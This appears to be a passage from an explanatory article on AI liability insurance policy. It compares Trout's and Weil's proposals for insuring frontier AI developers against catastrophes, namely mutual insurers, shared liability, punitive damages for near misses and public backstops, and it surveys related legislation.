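| Shared reputation | A disaster at one company would damage the others | Inspect them all |
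| Hope of a rescue | Government may help an important company after a disaster | Charge for the risk beforehand |
| Overconfidence | The company moving fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger | Bring in a more cautious party with money at stake |

As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. The survey is weaker evidence, because researchers can want more safety work without knowing how much each developer does.

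The question about Altman and Musk is also a problem for Trout's own proposal. A founder who would ignore $80 billion at risk may not change course to save part of a $200 million premium. An insurer's power to refuse cover would affect such a founder much more than its prices would, but a refusal can stop a company only if insurance is mandatory.

A shared reputation can also discourage companies from disclosing failures. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had built its reactor, and damaging information about both began to come out. The two settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. A developers' mutual would have the same reason to keep a member's failures quiet, so Weil's disclosure rule would be a useful addition to Trout's plan.

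### Would insurers have the means and motive?

Insurers try harder when one customer could cost them a lot. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers also tend to do better than general ones, which even sceptics like Abraham and Schwarcz accept.

Competition can weaken insurers' motive to invest in safety research. If one insurer spends $50 million developing a better way to contain models, a competitor that did not pay for the research can offer that insurer's newly safer customers a lower price. An insurer with no competitors would keep those customers. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopolies invest more in preventing losses, but the study was of public monopolies, which may behave differently from a private insurer.

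Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could have too little reason to raise the industry's standard of care. Courts often judge a company's care against normal practice in its industry, so the insurer would gain by bringing careless developers up to that standard. It would gain less by raising the standard, since more of its customers might then fall short and lose in court. Trout therefore prefers clear and strict liability, under which an insurer can save less money through legal manoeuvres and more by preventing accidents.

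Insurers also have to recognise a danger before they can price it. Trout finds that they cope fairly well with recognised dangers, even when the odds are uncertain, but badly with others. In the 1990s, for example, heavy publicity about the "Y2K" bug, which could make computers misread dates in 2000, led insurers to exclude the losses and press customers to repair their systems. Trout proposes that AI insurers search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with government.

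### Why Trout prefers a narrow mandate

Trout compares two ways to write the law:

| | Version he expects to achieve little | Version he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including routine product failures | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
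| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure failures or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including captives | Those with a strong financial rating, but no captive owned by one developer |

Under the broad law, insurers would sell many small policies, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn about the other risks as claims came in. One insurance insider told Trout that if such policies included catastrophes, an insurer might at best form a working group to study them. An insurer would have to study catastrophes before selling a $2 billion policy that could not exclude them.

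Trout would ban captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, because a captive would share its developer's optimism and have little reason to fund research that helped competitors. If the largest developers all used captives, there might also be too few other developers to support an insurance market.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop selling coverage above $500 million, a quarter of a $2 billion minimum. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them. Their engineers could work there temporarily, as nuclear engineers have done in their industry's safety programmes. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, which would make insurers share the risk. Trout expects such an association to cost developers more than a mutual and prevent fewer losses.

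A new mutual would need time to build reserves. Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for smaller policies. At those rates, five developers would each pay $120 million to $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, or $600 million to $1 billion in total. Ignoring expenses, the mutual would need 2 to 3.3 years without a claim to save enough for one full payout.

Until then, the mutual would depend on reinsurance or on members' promises to pay more after a loss. Those promises could fail when the mutual needed them, because a disaster at one AI company would probably make it harder for the others to raise money. Reinsurers with little invested in AI would be a safer source of funds.

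The members would also elect the mutual's board, so they might agree to be lenient with each other. A rating agency would be only a partial check, because it would mainly assess whether the mutual could pay its claims, not how much harm it left uncovered. The nuclear mutual that Trout takes as his model works alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant.

### Where Weil and Trout differ

Weil wants insurance to cover all the harm that private capital can realistically pay for, while Trout wants it to cover named catastrophes. Weil expects insurers to compete for customers, and Trout expects one specialist to serve the whole industry.

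They are closer in dollar terms than they seem. If a model did $200 billion of damage, Trout's minimum policy would pay $2 billion, or 1 percent of it. The insurer would have a strong reason to prevent the accident, but none to reduce the damage to $20 billion, since it would pay the same amount either way.

Many precautions work against both small and large accidents, and Weil relies on this overlap. Better protection against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring would reduce ordinary claims and also make it harder for a dangerous model to escape. He points out that the Hugging Face break-in involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, and that these could also lead to far worse accidents.

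This argument is convincing for escapes and break-ins, but much less convincing for a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, because the insurer may not see a series of small claims first. Trout's ban on excluding biological harm would at least force the insurer to consider that risk. Weil's broader policy would give insurers more claims to learn from. A law could combine the two by requiring general liability cover and a separate $2 billion for the named catastrophes.

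They also disagree about when the insurer should start paying. According to Trout, Weil would prefer the policy to pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. A developer with $5 billion in assets that caused $1 billion of harm would then pay for all of it, so it would still have a reason to be careful. But if the developer had $131 billion, as Anthropic reportedly does, its insurer would owe nothing for any smaller accident and would have little reason to guard against one. Weil's version therefore suits a start-up better than a rich developer. With a large deductible, say $500 million, the rich developer would still bear a serious loss, and its insurer would have a reason to help prevent accidents.

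### Sharing liability among developers

For larger losses, Weil suggests "shared residual liability", which would make every frontier developer pay part of what the responsible one could not. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets caused $300 billion of harm. If four competitors split the remaining $250 billion equally, each would pay $62.5 billion. If the chance of this were 1 in 1,000 a year, each competitor's expected cost from that developer's risk would be $62.5 million a year.

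The victims would be much better off if the competitors could pay. The effect on safety is less certain. The responsible developer would still lose at most $50 billion. Its competitors would have a reason to watch it but no right to inspect its models, and each could hope that another would do the watching. Trout doubts that shared liability alone would make developers monitor each other well, because shared payments did not get nuclear operators to police each other effectively before Three Mile Island. A mutual insurer would make developers pay before an accident and could inspect them all.

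The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would share liability more narrowly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, drafted it as a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that:

- kills at least 100 people or seriously injures at least 500,
- does more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or
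- significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.

If one frontier developer published a model's weights, another modified the model, and the modified version caused such a disaster, victims could collect full damages from either company. The company that paid could then recover part of the money from the other, according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Competitors that had no part in the model would owe nothing.

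The bill would also cancel contract terms that pass this liability on to customers. It would impose the strict liability that Trout wants, but it doesn't require insurance, so victims would still go unpaid if neither developer had enough money.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also proposes that courts make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. He presented an early version of this idea in the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. But the developer may still be able to pay after a smaller accident with the same cause, so the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe.

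Suppose that each year a practice has a chance n of causing a near miss and a chance c of causing a catastrophe with harm H. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive award D for each near miss should satisfy n × D = c × H, so D = cH/n.

If n is 1 in 100, c is 1 in 10,000 and H is $1 trillion, the award should be $10 billion. A developer facing that rule would have a reason to spend up to $100 million a year to remove the danger. But the award would be $100 billion if an expert persuaded the court that c was 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion if another persuaded it that c was 1 in 100,000. The court would have to choose a value for c, which insurers and AI researchers can't settle.

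Existing law is another obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the victim's actual damages. If the near miss had done $200 million of harm, a $10 billion award would be 50 times as large. Some states, including California, also bar insurance for punitive damages, so an insurer there would have no reason to help prevent such awards. The threat of these awards might lead developers to hide near misses, so the idea would also need compulsory incident reports.

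### A public backstop

A government backstop could help victims when losses exceed the insurance coverage. Weil uses the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act as a model and notes that Congress could set a limit other than the act's $100 billion. The act charges insurers nothing in advance, whereas Trout would have the government charge developers according to their risk.

Suppose the government covered losses between $20 billion and $100 billion. The fair annual charge would be $80 million for a careful developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of using all of that cover, and $400 million for a careless one with a 1-in-200 chance. If both paid a flat $240 million, the careful developer would subsidise the careless one, and neither would save anything by becoming safer. Trout gives the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as an example of this problem, because its main income is a fixed tax on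 each barrel of oil.

But to vary the charge, officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each company, which would require the expertise that compulsory private insurance was supposed to make unnecessary. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might eventually help, but says they need considerable work first.

### The main objections

**Insurers would have to guess at prices.** Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, and that insurers covered satellites before any satellite had a loss history. Satellites were easier to price because insurers soon learned something about the risk from each launch. An AI insurer could go decades without learning whether its price for catastrophe coverage was right. It could charge a high price and refund what it didn't use, as nuclear insurers do, but even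 a large refund wouldn't prove that the price had been too high.

**Few insurers would offer enough cover.** If companies must buy insurance to operate, a shortage of it can shut them down. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which must have liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't get it, Iran's exports fell sharply. Trout accepts that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be bad, which is why he wants a mutual insurer or a joint underwriting association ready to sell it. A law could also delay the insurance requirement until one of these was operating.

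**An insurance mandate could shut out smaller developers.** Most of the price of catastrophe cover can be the cost of holding capital, which even a careful start-up has to pay. A $200 million premium would take all the revenue of a company that earned $200 million, but 4 percent of the revenue of one that earned $5 billion. Weil argues that a company that can't afford its premium should change what it is doing, which would be right if the premium reflected only the danger. Trout would limit the mandate to the leading developers, and suggests that if it did cover smaller ones, the amount of insurance they must buy could grow with their activity.

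He pays less attention to newcomers that reach the frontier later. They would have to buy insurance from a mutual that their established competitors controlled, and it could refuse to cover them or charge an unfair price. A right to appeal to the insurance regulator would reduce that risk.

**Insurers might lobby for weak rules.** An insurer can reduce its claims by persuading courts or legislatures to limit liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that juries and judges may award more when they know a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of the insurance industry's influence. The study is the best reply, but it covered many insurers with different interests, whereas a single AI insurer owned by the developers would lobby for both itself and them.

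**Insurance might displace direct regulation.** Politicians could treat an insurance mandate as a reason not to build an expert agency. Trout answers that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers, for example, lobbied for a law requiring airbags. He also accepts that industries police themselves better when they fear government intervention, so his mutual would work best alongside a credible regulator. Weil's plan also needs one to handle the risks that insurers can't cover.

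### Has any legislature considered it?

No legislature appears to have required frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance, and no known bill before an American legislature would do so. Weil says linking verification to insurance would take only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most dangerous AI systems and allowed it to require insurance as a condition of a permit. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomed the insurance provision but worried that the agency would have too much discretion over who got a permit.

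A 2025 draft report by a California working group on frontier AI also named insurance as a possible policy tool. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the customer owes victims nothing, even a $2 billion policy gives neither the insurer nor the customer a reason to prevent harm.

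Europe came closer to requiring insurance, though for operators of "high-risk" AI systems rather than frontier developers. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make these operators carry liability insurance. The European Commission left that requirement out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022, and later withdrew the proposal.

American lawmakers have recently paid more attention to liability itself. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for people harmed by an AI system they never used to sue its developer, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Other senators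 have discussed direct regulation, including a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would instead protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee in May 2026. Under such a law, a developer's insurer would owe nothing for a catastrophe caused by ordinary carelessness, so requiring insurance would do almost nothing to prevent one.
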